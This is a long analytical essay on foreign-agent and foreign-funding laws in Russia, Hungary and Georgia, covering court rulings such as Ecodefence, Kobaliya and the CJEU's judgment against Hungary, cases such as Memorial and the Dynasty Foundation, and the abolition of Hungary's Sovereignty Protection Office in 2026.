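The evidence in *Ecodefence* suggests that officials paid little attention to the Constitutional Court's limits. The activities they treated as political included a medical association's distribution of free condoms and syringes, and criticism of a ban on watering gardens with drinking water. They also included a conference on the damage that dams and similar structures do to rivers, organized by Baikal Wave, an environmental group in Siberia. Protecting nature was excluded from the definition of political activity, but officials reasoned that expressing an opinion on the state's decisions about nature was political, so the exclusion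 covered only environmentalists who never commented on government.

Officials interpreted foreign funding just as loosely. When a hotel in Oslo refunded one organization's overpayment for rooms and conference facilities, the authorities counted the refund as foreign financing. Golos, an election-monitoring association, turned down prize money from Norway. An appeal court held that by refusing the money Golos had shown "the authority of an owner" over it and had therefore received it. Golos got that decision reversed only after Russia's human rights ombudsman intervened.

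By July 2015, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had identified at least 28 Russian court decisions in the groups' favor and at least 121 that upheld the authorities' use of the law. At least 20 organizations had stopped some or all of their work.

From March 2015, a group could apply to leave the register after a year without foreign funding or political activity. Sakhalin Environment Watch gave up foreign money as soon as the ministry listed it, but officials refused to remove it unless it repaid everything it had ever received from abroad.

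Legislators meanwhile attached new restrictions to the status. In November 2014 they barred registered groups from campaigning in elections or observing them. Observing elections was the whole purpose of Golos. In 2018 registered groups lost the right to nominate members of prison-monitoring boards and to review draft laws for corruption risks. None of these restrictions gave the public any more information about who funded the groups.

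### The Dynasty Foundation

Dmitry Zimin, a radio engineer who made his fortune with the telecommunications company VimpelCom, founded the Dynasty Foundation in 2002. According to the Russian rights group OVD-Info, it supported scientists, ran competitions for mathematics and science teachers, paid for public lectures and founded a prize for popular science books. Physics Today's *Russian scientists launch nonprofit research foundation* (2015) describes it as Russia's only private research funder and puts its total giving at about $30 million. In February 2015 Zimin became the first winner of a state award for "loyalty to science", which the education and science minister presented in person, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group.

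In May 2015, the Justice Ministry put the Dynasty foundation on the register. Zimin protested that the foundation gave money away and did not receive it, The Moscow Times (2015) reported. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, the ministry's grounds were that Zimin financed Dynasty from foreign bank accounts and that Dynasty had made grants to Liberal Mission, a group that promoted liberal ideas.

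The ministry had to stretch the law to reach this result. The 2012 definition listed foreign states, foreign organizations, foreign citizens and stateless people as foreign funding sources, along with Russian organizations they funded. Zimin was a Russian citizen living in Russia, and the law did not mention Russians who banked abroad. The ministry had a better argument on political activity, because the definition included financing such activity and Liberal Mission wanted to change how Russians thought about politics. But most of Dynasty's money went to science, which the law excluded from its definition of political activity.

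Dynasty could have stayed open under the label. But according to RFE/RL, the label would probably have ended its work with schools, libraries and state science programs, and Zimin refused on principle to give money in the name of a foreign agent. He withdrew the 435 million rubles (about $7.6 million) he had set aside for that year's grants. The foundation was fined 300,000 rubles for not registering and announced its liquidation in July, according to The Calvert Journal. The closure put at least 20 science and education projects at risk (The Moscow Times). By November, Russian scientists had started a new foundation to replace some of the lost support.

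Dynasty's closure ended its funding of Russian science and revealed nothing new about the source of the money, because the donor's identity had never been secret.

### Undesirable organizations

In the same month that Dynasty went on the register, Russia adopted a separate law on "undesirable organizations". It allows prosecutors to ban a foreign or international organization they consider a threat to the constitutional order, defense or security of the state. Unlike a foreign agent, which may keep working under its label, an undesirable organization must leave Russia, and people who take part in its work or fund it can go to prison.

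Zimin set up his next foundation, the Zimin Foundation, with his son Boris in 2015 to support independent education, journalism and science. In August 2025 the Prosecutor General's Office declared it undesirable and accused it of funding people "involved in extremist activities and terrorism", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia declares charitable Zimin Foundation ‘undesirable organisation’* (2025).

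In *Case of Andrey Rylkov Foundation and Others v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found these bans unforeseeable and arbitrary. Russian law had no explicit criteria for deciding which activities were undesirable and did not require the authorities to notify an organization of the decision, so a donor who checked the list could be funding a banned organization a week later.

### Media and individuals

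The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024) describes how Russia extended its foreign-agent law after 2015. Each extension applied the law to new people and changed the grounds for designation.

| Year | Who could now go on the register | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Russian nonprofits | Any foreign funding, plus political activity |
| 2017 | Foreign media organizations | Any foreign funding |
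| 2019 | Individuals and Russian companies | Foreign money, plus creating or sharing material from listed media |
| 2020 | Unregistered groups, and individuals with no link to listed media | Foreign money, plus political activity or, for individuals, gathering military information |
| 2022 | Any person or organization, Russian or foreign | Foreign support or "influence", plus political activity or publishing for a general audience |

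Almost any foreign broadcaster met the 2017 test for designation, because nearly all its money comes from abroad. The ministry first designated Voice of America, the television channel Current Time, and RFE/RL with six of its projects. RFE/RL did not label its material as required. The authorities treated each publication as a separate offense and fined RFE/RL and its director a total of 948.8 million rubles, roughly 16 million euros, in 1,044 cases, and RFE/RL's Russian operation went bankrupt.

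The first individuals on the register included a feminist activist, the veteran human rights campaigner Lev Ponomarev and three journalists who had worked with RFE/RL. They had to report their income and spending to the ministry, including personal expenses. They also had to put a notice on everything they published, even posts on their own social media. The notice had to be in letters twice the size of the main text, or last 15 seconds in a video. On platforms that limit the length of a post, it left almost no room for anything else. News outlets had to state a listed person's status whenever they mentioned them.

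A very small sum could meet the foreign-funding condition. The ministry listed the election monitor Artem Vazhenkov for cashing in airline bonus miles with someone who turned out to be a foreigner. The League of Voters, an independent monitoring group, went on the register because of a donation of less than three euros from someone whose nationality it could not check. Prosecutors later had the group dissolved.

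### Memorial

Memorial grew out of efforts in the last years of the Soviet Union to document the state's crimes. Its two main organizations were International Memorial, which kept archives and databases on Soviet repression, and the Memorial Human Rights Centre, which worked on current abuses. The Justice Ministry listed the center as a foreign agent in 2014 and International Memorial in 2016.

Registration affected even a local branch without foreign donors. Yekaterinburg Memorial had received nothing directly from abroad, but International Memorial had paid its electricity and telephone bills, and the authorities counted this as foreign financing. A court fined the branch, which had no money or property of its own, 300,000 rubles for not registering and another 300,000 on each of two occasions for leaving the label off online publications. The regional education ministry told schools and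 universities to limit teachers' and students' participation in its events.

The authorities then repeatedly fined the two national organizations for missing labels. International Memorial was penalized for failing to label its social media accounts, a database of Soviet secret police officers, a board game about Soviet history and books it had brought to a book fair. The fines totaled 4.5 million rubles for International Memorial and its chairman, and 1.6 million for the Human Rights Centre and its chairman.

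In November 2021 prosecutors asked the courts to dissolve International Memorial and the Memorial Human Rights Centre. On December 28 the Supreme Court ordered International Memorial's liquidation, and the next day the Moscow City Court ordered the Human Rights Centre's. The judges found "gross and repetitive" violations and said the organizations had concealed their status from the public. The claim of concealment seems doubtful, since the ministry's register was public and Memorial had spent years contesting its listing in open court.

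In *Kobaliya*, the ECtHR found that the main case against the two organizations rested on their failure to label their internet pages, at a time when the rules did not yet formally require it, and to stamp one book at a fair. The court regarded these as minor, formal violations. The Russian government had earlier stressed to the ECtHR that the law did not provide for dissolving a group that failed to register, but Memorial, which was on the register, was dissolved over its labeling.

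On December 29 the ECtHR had told Russia to suspend the dissolution while it considered the case. International Memorial asked the Supreme Court to comply, but the court refused in March 2022, saying that liquidation posed no danger to life and would do no irreparable harm to the organization. Officials struck International Memorial off the register of legal entities on April 5, and Russian law has no procedure for restoring an organization after that. The state seized its Moscow office and bank account. Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize later that year.

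Its members carried on without a legal entity, so in March 2024 the Justice Ministry also registered their unincorporated successor, the Memorial Centre for Human Rights Defence, as a foreign agent. The ministry accused it of spreading "inaccurate information" that damaged the image of Russia and its armed forces, according to Caucasian Knot's *ECtHR finds Russian law on foreign agents as violating ECHR* (2024). Another successor project, Support for Political Prisoners. Memorial, was still active in July 2026, when it published a long annual report on political repression.

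### Influence without money

On July 14, 2022, Russia replaced all its earlier foreign-agent laws with a single act. It covers anyone who has received foreign support "and/or is under foreign influence in other forms". Support includes money, advice on methods and help with organization. Influence can consist of "persuasion". Anyone influenced by a foreign source also counts as a foreign source, so the influence may pass through several Russians before it reaches the person on the register.

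Suppose a physics teacher in Kazan makes popular videos about science, and a friend at a museum in Berlin suggests how to film the experiments. The friend pays nothing and asks for nothing. The ministry can still act, because the teacher has received guidance from a foreign source and published for a general audience.

Foreign agents may not teach minors or work in state schools and universities. They may not hold public office, support election campaigns, or organize or finance public events. They cannot receive state grants or public contracts. Shops must sell foreign agents' books in opaque packaging marked "18+", under the rules that apply to pornography. Two lawyers on the register, Ivan Pavlov and Valeriya Vetoshkina, lost their access to state secrets, so they could no longer defend clients in secret cases.

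Other rules cut off income. Russian companies may not advertise in foreign agents' media. Yuri Dud, who interviews public figures on YouTube, and the political scientist Yekaterina Shulman had both used advertising revenue to pay their teams. Since March 2025, Russian payers must also put a foreign agent's royalties, rent, dividends and proceeds from property sales into a special ruble account. The owner cannot withdraw the money until the ministry removes them from the register. This affects even exiles, who may still own a flat in Moscow or have books on sale there.

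Under the version of the law considered in *Kobaliya*, a foreign agent who committed more than two administrative offenses within a year, such as omitting the label or filing a late report, faced up to two years in prison. In October 2025 Russia changed the law so that one earlier penalty is enough for prosecution. Failing to register as a foreign agent while collecting military information that foreigners could use against Russia carries up to five years in prison.

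### The rulings from Strasbourg

Seventy-three organizations brought the 61 joined applications in *Ecodefence*, which the ECtHR decided unanimously on June 14, 2022. The court found that the terms "political activity" and "foreign funding" were so vague, and officials applied them so unpredictably, that nobody could tell in advance what would lead to registration. It accepted that a state may have good reason to regulate foreign involvement in elections or political movements more strictly, but the law went far beyond such cases.

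The European Court of Human Rights objected to the "foreign agent" label because the law presumed that a funder controlled its grantee and gave the grantee no way to prove otherwise. The authorities had not shown in any of the cases that an organization acted for a foreign party. The court also considered the fines disproportionate. Registered groups paid 100,000 to 300,000 rubles for failing to submit required information, while other nonprofits paid 3,000 to 5,000. The court concluded that the law violated freedom of association, and that Russia had separately breached the Convention by liquidating International Memorial in defiance of the court's order.

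*Kobaliya* joined 107 applications from organizations, media outlets and individuals. In October 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found violations of free expression, free association and private life. It held that forcing people to describe themselves as foreign agents violated their right not to speak, and that barring them from teaching or publishing for children had nothing to do with transparency. The judges wrote that the legislation bore "the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". The court's summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), describes the law's purpose as punishment and intimidation.

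Russia stopped submitting arguments in newly communicated cases after March 2022, so the judges in *Kobaliya* heard no defense of the 2022 law. They had the government's arguments for the earlier versions, but the 2022 law dropped the foreign-funding requirement, which would have made it harder to defend as a financial transparency measure.

The rulings changed nothing in Russia, partly because they came so late. The first complaint reached the court in 2013, nine years before the judgment, and many of the organizations had closed by the time the court ruled. The International Bar Association's *European Court of Human Rights rules ‘too late’ on foreign agents law* criticizes the delay in its title. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the Convention that September. The ECtHR could still judge earlier events,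 but it cannot enforce a judgment against a government that ignores it.

Russia said it would pay compensation only under judgments from before March 15, 2022, and only in rubles to Russian bank accounts, the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reported. The *Ecodefence* judgment came three months after that date. The 2022 law, which further broadened the definitions at issue in that case, came exactly one month after the judgment. The largest award in *Kobaliya*, 955,440 euros, went to Radio Liberty's Russian service and its director, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *Russia Lost Another Case at Strasbourg Court on "Foreign Agents" Legislation*.

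### The register in 2026

By June 2026 the authorities had added more than 1,200 people and organizations to the register (Meduza 2026). The number currently listed is lower because the ministry removes some entries, such as those of liquidated organizations. Oleg Sviridenko, a deputy justice minister, told a parliamentary commission that if foreign funding were still the only criterion, the law would cover just 4 percent of foreign agents. He presented this as a success of the 2022 law and said that "money isn't even needed anymore". His statement is also an official admission that the register no longer serves its original purpose, since readers who see the label will almost always learn nothing about funding.

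The Justice Ministry's published reasons for listing people are mostly about what they have said. In July 2026 the ministry listed Boris Nadezhdin, a politician who had tried to run for president on an anti-war platform. Its *On the Register of Foreign Agents* (2026) accuses him of helping to produce other foreign agents' material, spreading false information about government policy and the electoral system, and calling people to unauthorized rallies. It mentions no foreign payment. The listing came two months before a parliamentary election and barred him from elected office.

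In August 2026 the ministry added the news site Mediazona and several individuals to the register. Its stated reasons included opposing the war in Ukraine, sharing the material of undesirable organizations and, for one person, "propaganda" of LGBT relationships (the Justice Ministry's notice of August 21, 2026). The ministry also noted that several of those listed live outside Russia. Novaya Gazeta, the newspaper that the Nobel laureate Dmitry Muratov edited for most of its history, went on the register the same year, according to OVD-Info. On October 23 the ministry listed five more people, all of whom it said had opposed the war (NEWSru.co.il, 2026).

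## Hungary: a funding register, a sovereignty office and their repeal

Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán made foreign-funded groups register in 2017 and set up an office to investigate them in 2024. In 2025 it proposed to make some of them ask permission before taking money from abroad. Unlike Russia, Hungary belongs to the European Union, whose top court can impose financial penalties on a member state that ignores its judgments. A ruling by that court led Hungary to repeal the register, while the office was abolished as a result of an election.

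### The register of 2017

Hungary's parliament passed the Law on the Transparency of Organisations which receive Support from Abroad in June 2017. The government said it was defending the country against the influence of George Soros, a Hungarian-born American financier whose foundations supported several Hungarian rights groups. According to Philea's *European Court declares that Hungary’s foreign-funding restrictions violate EU law* (2020), no other EU country had restricted foreign funding in this way before.

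The law required associations and foundations to register based only on how much money they received from abroad. The threshold was 7.2 million forints in a year, worth about 23,500 euros in 2017 and about 20,800 by 2020, as the forint weakened. Sports associations, religious organizations and groups representing national minorities were exempt.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Hungary* (2020) sets out the duties. A group that crossed the threshold had 15 days to notify the court that kept the register of nonprofits. A ministry then published the group's name on a free website. The group had to call itself an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad" on its homepage and in its publications. It also had to declare its foreign income every year and name each foreign donor who gave 500,000 forints (about 1,500 euros) or more.

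If a group failed to comply, the public prosecutor warned it twice, then asked a court to fine it between 10,000 and 900,000 forints, or about 30 to 2,700 euros. The court could also dissolve the group at the prosecutor's request. A group left the register if its foreign income stayed below the threshold for the following year.

These rules were much milder than Russia's. The fines were small, and the label, unlike Russia's, accurately described every group that carried it. Hungary argued in court that the duties were neutrally worded and concerned an objective fact, and that the label was not stigmatizing.

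### The ruling against the register

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, sued Hungary in February 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against Hungary on June 18, 2020.

The judges first considered the free movement of capital. EU treaties forbid restrictions on capital moving between member states or between them and other countries, and the CJEU had long counted gifts as capital, so a donation from Vienna to Budapest had the same basic protection as an investment. The judges found that the register, the label and the publication of donors' names would together create "a climate of distrust" and deter people abroad from giving. Hungary replied that the law applied to money from abroad, not to foreigners as such, and that its authorities could monitor domestic donations more easily. The judges held that treating donors differently according to where they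 live indirectly discriminates by nationality.

Hungary also objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of the law's effects in practice. The CJEU held that an analysis of the law's provisions was enough. The judgment is therefore good authority on what EU law forbids, but it doesn't show how much money Hungarian groups lost.

A government may restrict the movement of capital if it has a good enough reason, and Hungary's main reason was transparency. The judges accepted that this can be a legitimate aim, since some nonprofits have a significant influence on public debate. They also said that a state may regulate donations from outside the EU more strictly than donations from other member states. But they found two faults in how Hungary had pursued transparency.

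The law applied indiscriminately to any foreign donor and almost any recipient, when it could have focused on organizations likely to have a real influence on public life. A birdwatching club that received 25,000 euros from an Austrian foundation for nest boxes would have had the same duties as a group running a national campaign on migration.

Legislators wrote in the law's preamble that foreign groups could use such donations to promote their own interests and could endanger the country's political and economic interests. The judges also held that transparency could not justify a law that presumed all foreign support, and every group receiving it, to be "intrinsically liable" to cause such harm. They read the label in light of the preamble, so its accuracy did not help Hungary's case.

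As a fallback, Hungary argued that the law protected public security by combating money laundering, terrorism and organized crime. It cited a rise in foreign funding of Hungarian nonprofits from about 228 million euros in 2010 to 565 million in 2015. The CJEU accepts this kind of defense only if there is a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat", and a rise in donations does not establish one. The judges added that the law's thresholds were far too low to match such a threat.

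After rejecting the economic defense, the judges turned to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, which they do when they try to justify restricting a freedom guaranteed by the treaties. European Law Blog's *Protecting civil society organisations in the member states* (2020) calls simultaneous violations of economic freedoms and Charter rights "integrated" infringements. The CJEU could therefore use a rule about capital to protect nonprofits. It found that the law also violated freedom of association, respect for private life and the protection of personal data, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

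The law would be just as indiscriminate without its preamble, which weakens the possible objection that the ruling depends too much on the preamble and that a shrewder government could impose the same duties without explaining its suspicions. A law would have a much better chance of being upheld if it applied only to organizations with large public campaigns and made them report their major donors at home and abroad.

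### Audits in place of the register

Justice minister Judit Varga responded that society could legitimately expect nonprofits to be open about their funding and that the government would ensure this "with due regard to the Court's judgment". She also noted that the EU keeps a register of organizations that try to influence its decisions, according to the Hungarian government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations* (2020). The comparison is weak because the EU register covers organizations based on their activities, while the Hungarian law applied based on the source of their funding.

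The government was slow to act on the ruling. Kiss (2020), a Hungarian environmental lawyer, wrote in September 2020 that the law was still in force and affecting nonprofits. Parliament repealed it in spring 2021, after the Commission took the first step toward seeking financial penalties.

Under the law that replaced the funding register, the State Audit Office checks associations and foundations with total assets of at least 20 million forints, then about 55,000 euros. Sports, religious and minority groups are again exempt. The new law imposes no label and can also cover groups with only Hungarian donors, which removed the discrimination that the CJEU had condemned. But it brought private money under an office that otherwise audits public money, and an audit takes staff time even when the auditors find nothing wrong.

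### The Sovereignty Protection Office

In December 2023 parliament passed the Law on the Protection of National Sovereignty. The government wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2022 election, when money from American donors had reached the opposition's campaign, so one part of the law tightened the ban on foreign money in election campaigns. JURIST's *EU refers Hungary to ECJ over Sovereignty Protection Act* (2024) reports prison terms of up to three years under the law. These were for breaking the campaign funding rules, and the Commission accepted that a state may punish this.

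The other part created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which began work on February 1, 2024, under Tamás Lánczi. Its task was to identify people and organizations whose activities served foreign interests and could influence voters or democratic processes, particularly if they used foreign support. The law set no minimum sum and did not require anyone to register, and the office decided for itself whom to investigate.

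According to *Advocate General Kokott* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the office could demand any information, including personal data, and pass it to other authorities. It could publish its findings, and no court could review its investigations. It could not impose fines, or suspend or close a group.

In June 2024 the office opened inquiries into Transparency International Hungary, the national branch of an anti-corruption organization, and Átlátszó, an investigative news site. Both received grants from abroad. The office sent them questions about their funding and work, and later published a report that presented Átlátszó as part of a foreign-funded network harming Hungary. Transparency International Hungary asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law, but the court rejected its complaint that November.

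The Sovereignty Protection Office could only ask questions and publish reports, but when it accused a group of serving foreign interests, the accusation was itself the penalty and carried the authority of the state. The group could publish a reply, but it could not make the office prove its case before the report came out. A group facing a fine under the 2017 law would at least have had a hearing before a judge, who could ask the prosecutor for proof.

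The office's power to demand information may have harmed journalists more than its reports did. For example, a town hall clerk who knows that the mayor's cousin is winning inflated contracts might consider telling the news site Átlátszó, but would have to weigh the chance that the office will demand the site's records and pass the clerk's name to the authorities. If the clerk keeps quiet, nobody outside the town hall learns about the contracts.

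For the same reason, the harm is hard to measure. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) describes the office as a means of targeting independent journalists, civil society groups and academics with foreign funding. EUobserver's *The EU Commission has blinked first*, an opinion piece, argues that Orbán's earlier laws had a chilling effect that continued after the CJEU struck them down. Neither the legal findings nor these accounts count sources who stayed silent or donors who withdrew. Still, the office's powers directly enabled it to cause such harm, and by targeting an anti-corruption group and an investigative newsroom early on, it gave others good reason to be cautious.

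### The Commission's second case

The Commission began proceedings over the sovereignty law in February 2024 and announced in October that it would take Hungary to court. It filed the case on December 4, 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 4 December 2024*, 2025). It did not ask the judges to suspend the law, although some civil society groups had requested this, Euronews (2024) reported. The office therefore continued its investigations during the case.

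An advocate general usually proposes a solution before the CJEU decides a major case, and Juliane Kokott did so in this one on February 12, 2026. Hungary had argued that the EU had no say because a state alone decides how to protect its sovereignty, national identity and security. Kokott rejected this argument because the sovereignty office's powers were legally binding and could affect cross-border business, which EU law covers.

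Kokott accepted much of the law's purpose, agreeing that a state may legitimately try to prevent lobbying on behalf of foreign interests, covert attempts to influence its democratic debate, and disinformation from abroad. But she thought some of the office's powers went further than these aims required and indirectly discriminated against service providers from other countries. The restrictions on foreign-supported work also interfered with the movement of capital, as the 2017 register had.

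Kokott's opinion treats the threat of a damaging report as a harm in itself. She found that the prospect of an investigation, of "accusatory or stigmatising reports" and of criminal proceedings could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves. The duty to help identify anonymous sources had a similar effect. The measures also made it harder for associations to work and raise funds. Kokott also found that the law did not clearly protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients or set clear enough limits on the office's use of personal data.

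An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges but usually indicates how they will rule, according to Telex's *The law establishing the office for the protection of sovereignty* (2026). There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

### The bill of May 2025

While that case was pending, a member of parliament from Fidesz, Orbán's party, introduced a much harsher bill "on the transparency of public life" in May 2025. It covered nonprofits and companies, including publishers, that used foreign support to influence public life in ways the government considered a threat to sovereignty. The Sovereignty Protection Office would have proposed organizations for a list, and the government would have listed them by decree.

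| | 2017 law | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The group itself, by applying the threshold | The government, on the office's proposal |
| Trigger | 7.2 million forints a year from abroad | Any foreign support, plus a supposed threat to sovereignty |
| Foreign donations | Allowed, but publicly declared | Only with the tax authority's permission |
| Domestic donations | Unaffected | Donors had to declare that the money was not foreign |
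| Fine | Up to 900,000 forints | 25 times the sum accepted without permission |

Under the bill, a listed news site that accepted 2,000 euros from a reader in Vienna without permission could have been fined 50,000 euros. The highest fine under the 2017 law was about 2,700 euros. Listed groups would also have lost the right to receive the 1 percent of income tax that Hungarians can assign to a nonprofit. The rule requiring domestic donors to sign a formal declaration might have done the most damage to sites that depend on small gifts, because few people would sign one to give ten euros.

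The bill's title was misleading, because a transparency law makes public who paid for something and leaves people to judge, while this bill would have let the government stop the payment. It also combined the broad discretion of Russia's later foreign-agent laws with the prior permission that Belarus and Azerbaijan require.

Tens of thousands of people protested in Budapest, some of them outside the office, and the Commission urged the government to withdraw the bill. In early June, Fidesz postponed the vote until the autumn. Its parliamentary leader, Máté Kocsis, said the party agreed on the goal but was still debating the means. Fidesz also had reason to avoid months of demonstrations, with an election due in the spring of 2026 and Péter Magyar's new Tisza party ahead in many polls. It had enough votes to pass the bill at any time, but it never held the vote.

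### The repeal

Tisza won the election on April 12, 2026 (Urania Institute, 2026). Magyar had promised during the campaign to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, and doing so was one of the new government's first measures.

Fidesz had written the office into the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution, so abolishing it required the votes of two-thirds of all 199 members of parliament, or 133. Tisza had enough seats, and parliament removed the provision on June 15, as Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reports. A government with only 110 seats could have cut the office's budget or left its posts empty, but it could not have removed the office from the constitution.

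On June 30 parliament abolished the office by 135 votes to 44, with six abstentions. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally voted against the bill, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk abstained. *Délelőtt megszavazták, éjjel kihirdették* (Windisch, 2026) reports that the state promulgated the law that same night. The law took effect in mid-July.

Legislators gave reasons for the repeal that are unusually blunt for a statute. According to Német (2026), they declared that the office performed no real public function, that its founders had created it purely for political ends, and that its true purpose was to put pressure on citizens, organizations and news outlets. They called such activity undesirable in a constitutional democracy.

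Fidesz defended the office as one of Hungary's most important institutions of self-defense and said Tisza was dismantling it as the country's sovereignty faced grave challenges from both east and west. Lánczi's claim that Brussels had ordered the abolition is unconvincing, because Tisza had promised it to voters and won. The Commission certainly wanted it, and Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice, had already welcomed it as an important step toward restoring the rule of law (Papp, 2026, *Az Európai Bizottság üdvözli a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését*). The worry about foreign interference is more serious, and Kokott had accepted it in principle, but Fidesz offered little defense of the office's record. When the bill reached the justice committee on June 8, the former justice minister Bence Tuzson spoke only two sentences about it, and the other two Fidesz members present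 did not ask to speak.

### What remains

The Ministry of Justice absorbed the office and its assets but has no duty to continue its work (Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026)). Lánczi and the deputy presidents lost their posts without severance pay. Hungary no longer has the 2017 register or the 2024 office, and the 2025 bill never became law.

Other rules appear to have survived. The 2021 audit law is a separate statute, and accounts of the June vote mention no change to it or to the ban on foreign money in election campaigns. There is a good case for keeping the campaign ban, because it protects elections without restricting newspapers or anti-corruption groups that support no candidate. The audits are harder to defend unless the State Audit Office can show what they add to the annual accounts nonprofits already file.

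As the office's successor, the ministry presumably holds its files, which may include personal data about journalists, donors and staff. Kokott found that the law set no adequate limits on processing this data, so the people concerned have a strong argument for asking the ministry to delete it.

The repeal does not automatically end the Commission's case either. In this kind of action, the CJEU judges a country's laws as they stood when the deadline in the Commission's final warning expired, which was in 2024. The Commission can withdraw the case now that the office is gone. If it does not, the court could still decide whether an EU member state may set up an office that investigates and publicly accuses foreign-funded groups but cannot fine them.

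## Georgia: from a foreign-influence register to control of grants

Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, first created a register of groups with foreign income and then added a close copy of the American FARA. In April 2025 Georgia also adopted a rule requiring permission for foreign money, and since March 2026 people who break it can go to prison. A similar proposal in Hungary never reached a vote in parliament. All three Georgian laws remain in force, so a single nonprofit may be subject to all of them at once.

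### The register of 2024

In March 2023 Georgia's parliament took up two bills, one on the "transparency of foreign influence" and one on the registration of foreign agents. Georgian Dream withdrew both after mass protests in Tbilisi. In April 2024 it brought back the first bill, which opponents called the "Russian law". The party said it had changed only one term, replacing "agent of foreign influence" with "organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The new protests drew well over 100,000 people at their peak, in a country of under four million. Parliament passed the bill on May 14, President Salome Zourabichvili vetoed it, and parliament overrode the veto on May 28.

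According to the Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024), the law applies to nonprofits, broadcasters, newspapers and news sites that get more than 20 percent of their yearly income from a "foreign power". Sports federations and blood institutions are exempt. A foreign power can be a government, a foundation or a single foreign citizen. Money that arrives through an intermediary also counts, so a group may have to find out where its Georgian donors got their funds.

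Registered groups must file a financial declaration every year. A group that fails to register or file faces a fine of 25,000 lari, about $9,300, and the fine for withholding information from the Justice Ministry is 5,000 lari. The law carries no prison terms, but the ministry can register a group against its will. It can also check as often as twice a year whether a group should be on the register, sometimes in response to a written tip.

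At the last reading, legislators also let the ministry demand sensitive personal data, a category that in Georgia includes political views, religious beliefs and details of a person's sex life. The Venice Commission saw "no justification whatsoever" for this. A disability activist interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) said their group had considered registering but dropped the idea because the ministry wanted medical data that the group had no right to disclose about the people it helped.

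The commission recommended repealing the law. Georgian officials could not explain to the commission why an organization with 20 percent foreign income should be presumed to be under foreign influence.

### The copy of FARA

Most foreign-funded groups refused to register, and Georgian Dream cited their refusal as its reason for a second, harsher law. Parliament adopted that law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, on April 1, 2025, and it took effect on May 31. The explanatory note called the law "an exact analogue" of the American act.

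The Council of Europe's Expert Council on NGO Law found in its *Opinion on the Law of Georgia “Foreign Agents Registration Act”* (2025) that the Georgian act's ten substantive provisions closely follow FARA's. They include a definition of "prints" that lists sheet music, visiting cards and engravings, and a rule about sending material through "interstate" commerce, although Georgia has no states. The maximum fines are 10,000 and 5,000 lari, the same figures that FARA's text gives in dollars, though a general American sentencing law has since raised the US maximum. The prison terms also match, at up to five years for a willful violation and six months for some labeling offenses.

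The duties also follow FARA's, including the ten-day deadline for registering and the label on each publication. An agent must submit its contracts, a complete list of employees and its directors' home addresses. The Anti-Corruption Bureau enforced the act until March 2026, when the State Audit Office took over.

### Government consent for foreign grants

In the same month that parliament adopted the copy of FARA, it amended the Law on Grants to require foreign donors to get the government's consent before giving a grant. A group that took a grant without this consent faced a fine of twice the grant's value. A government decree then limited consent to grants that fit "the government's program, key strategic documents, and the state's interests". In June 2025 parliament extended the definition of a grant to technical and expert help, so a foreign specialist who trained a group's staff for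 free could also need approval.

The harshest changes came on March 4, 2026. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) explains in *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026) that a grant now includes any foreign support that might be used to influence the authorities or "any part of society" on policy. This can include general funding that the donor did not intend for political work. Service contracts that officials regard as disguised grants now also require consent. Foreign organizations need consent too if their work essentially concerns Georgia, so moving abroad, to Vilnius for example, does not exempt a group from the rule.

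The same package created several crimes. The penalties below come from ICNL and, for money laundering, from JAMnews' *Parliament of Georgia passes package of laws on control over foreign funding*.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|
| Taking or using a foreign grant or technical help without consent | Six years in prison |
| Paying a foreigner or foreign organization for political activity concerning Georgia | Six years |
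| Laundering money in connection with such activity | Twelve years, with a minimum of nine |
| Systematic public calls for mass disobedience that threaten Georgia's interests | Three years |

Courts can also order the liquidation of an organization that breaks the grant rules. A business that campaigns publicly on political issues unrelated to its trade faces a fine of 20,000 lari, and a second offense is a crime. People who work for an organization that gets more than 20 percent of its income from foreign sources may not belong to a political party for eight years.

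The grant rules apply retroactively. Groups with unspent money from earlier grants had until April 4, 2026, to ask for permission to use it. While the bill was pending, a person interviewed for the Jamestown Foundation's *Georgia Tightens Grip on Dissent with Controversial Laws* said that someone who already had a donated wheelchair and then spoke about wheelchair users' rights could count as a grant recipient engaged in politics. Parliament has since amended the law again to exempt some funding from the approval rule. The lawyers in JAMnews' *Lawyers on amendments to Georgia's grants law* doubt that this changes much, because the broad wording of the March definitions remains.

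### "This is only what the United States does"

Georgian Dream has relied on the American precedent since 2024, when it cited FARA alongside Australian and Israeli laws. The comparison fails for the 2024 register because FARA applies to those who act as agents of a foreign principal, while the Georgian law applies to organizations that receive foreign money. The Venice Commission described the Georgian rule as an "automatic, unevidenced and irrebuttable presumption" that funders influence or control their grantees.

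A Georgian legal aid group that gets a quarter of its income from a Dutch foundation must register even if it chooses its own cases, and it cannot get off the register by proving its independence. Only about 5 percent of FARA's registrants are nonprofits, by a count the commission cites, while the Georgian law applies mainly to nonprofits and news outlets. The Israeli law is no closer a precedent, since it counts only money from foreign governments.

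| | US FARA | Georgia, 2024 | Georgia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
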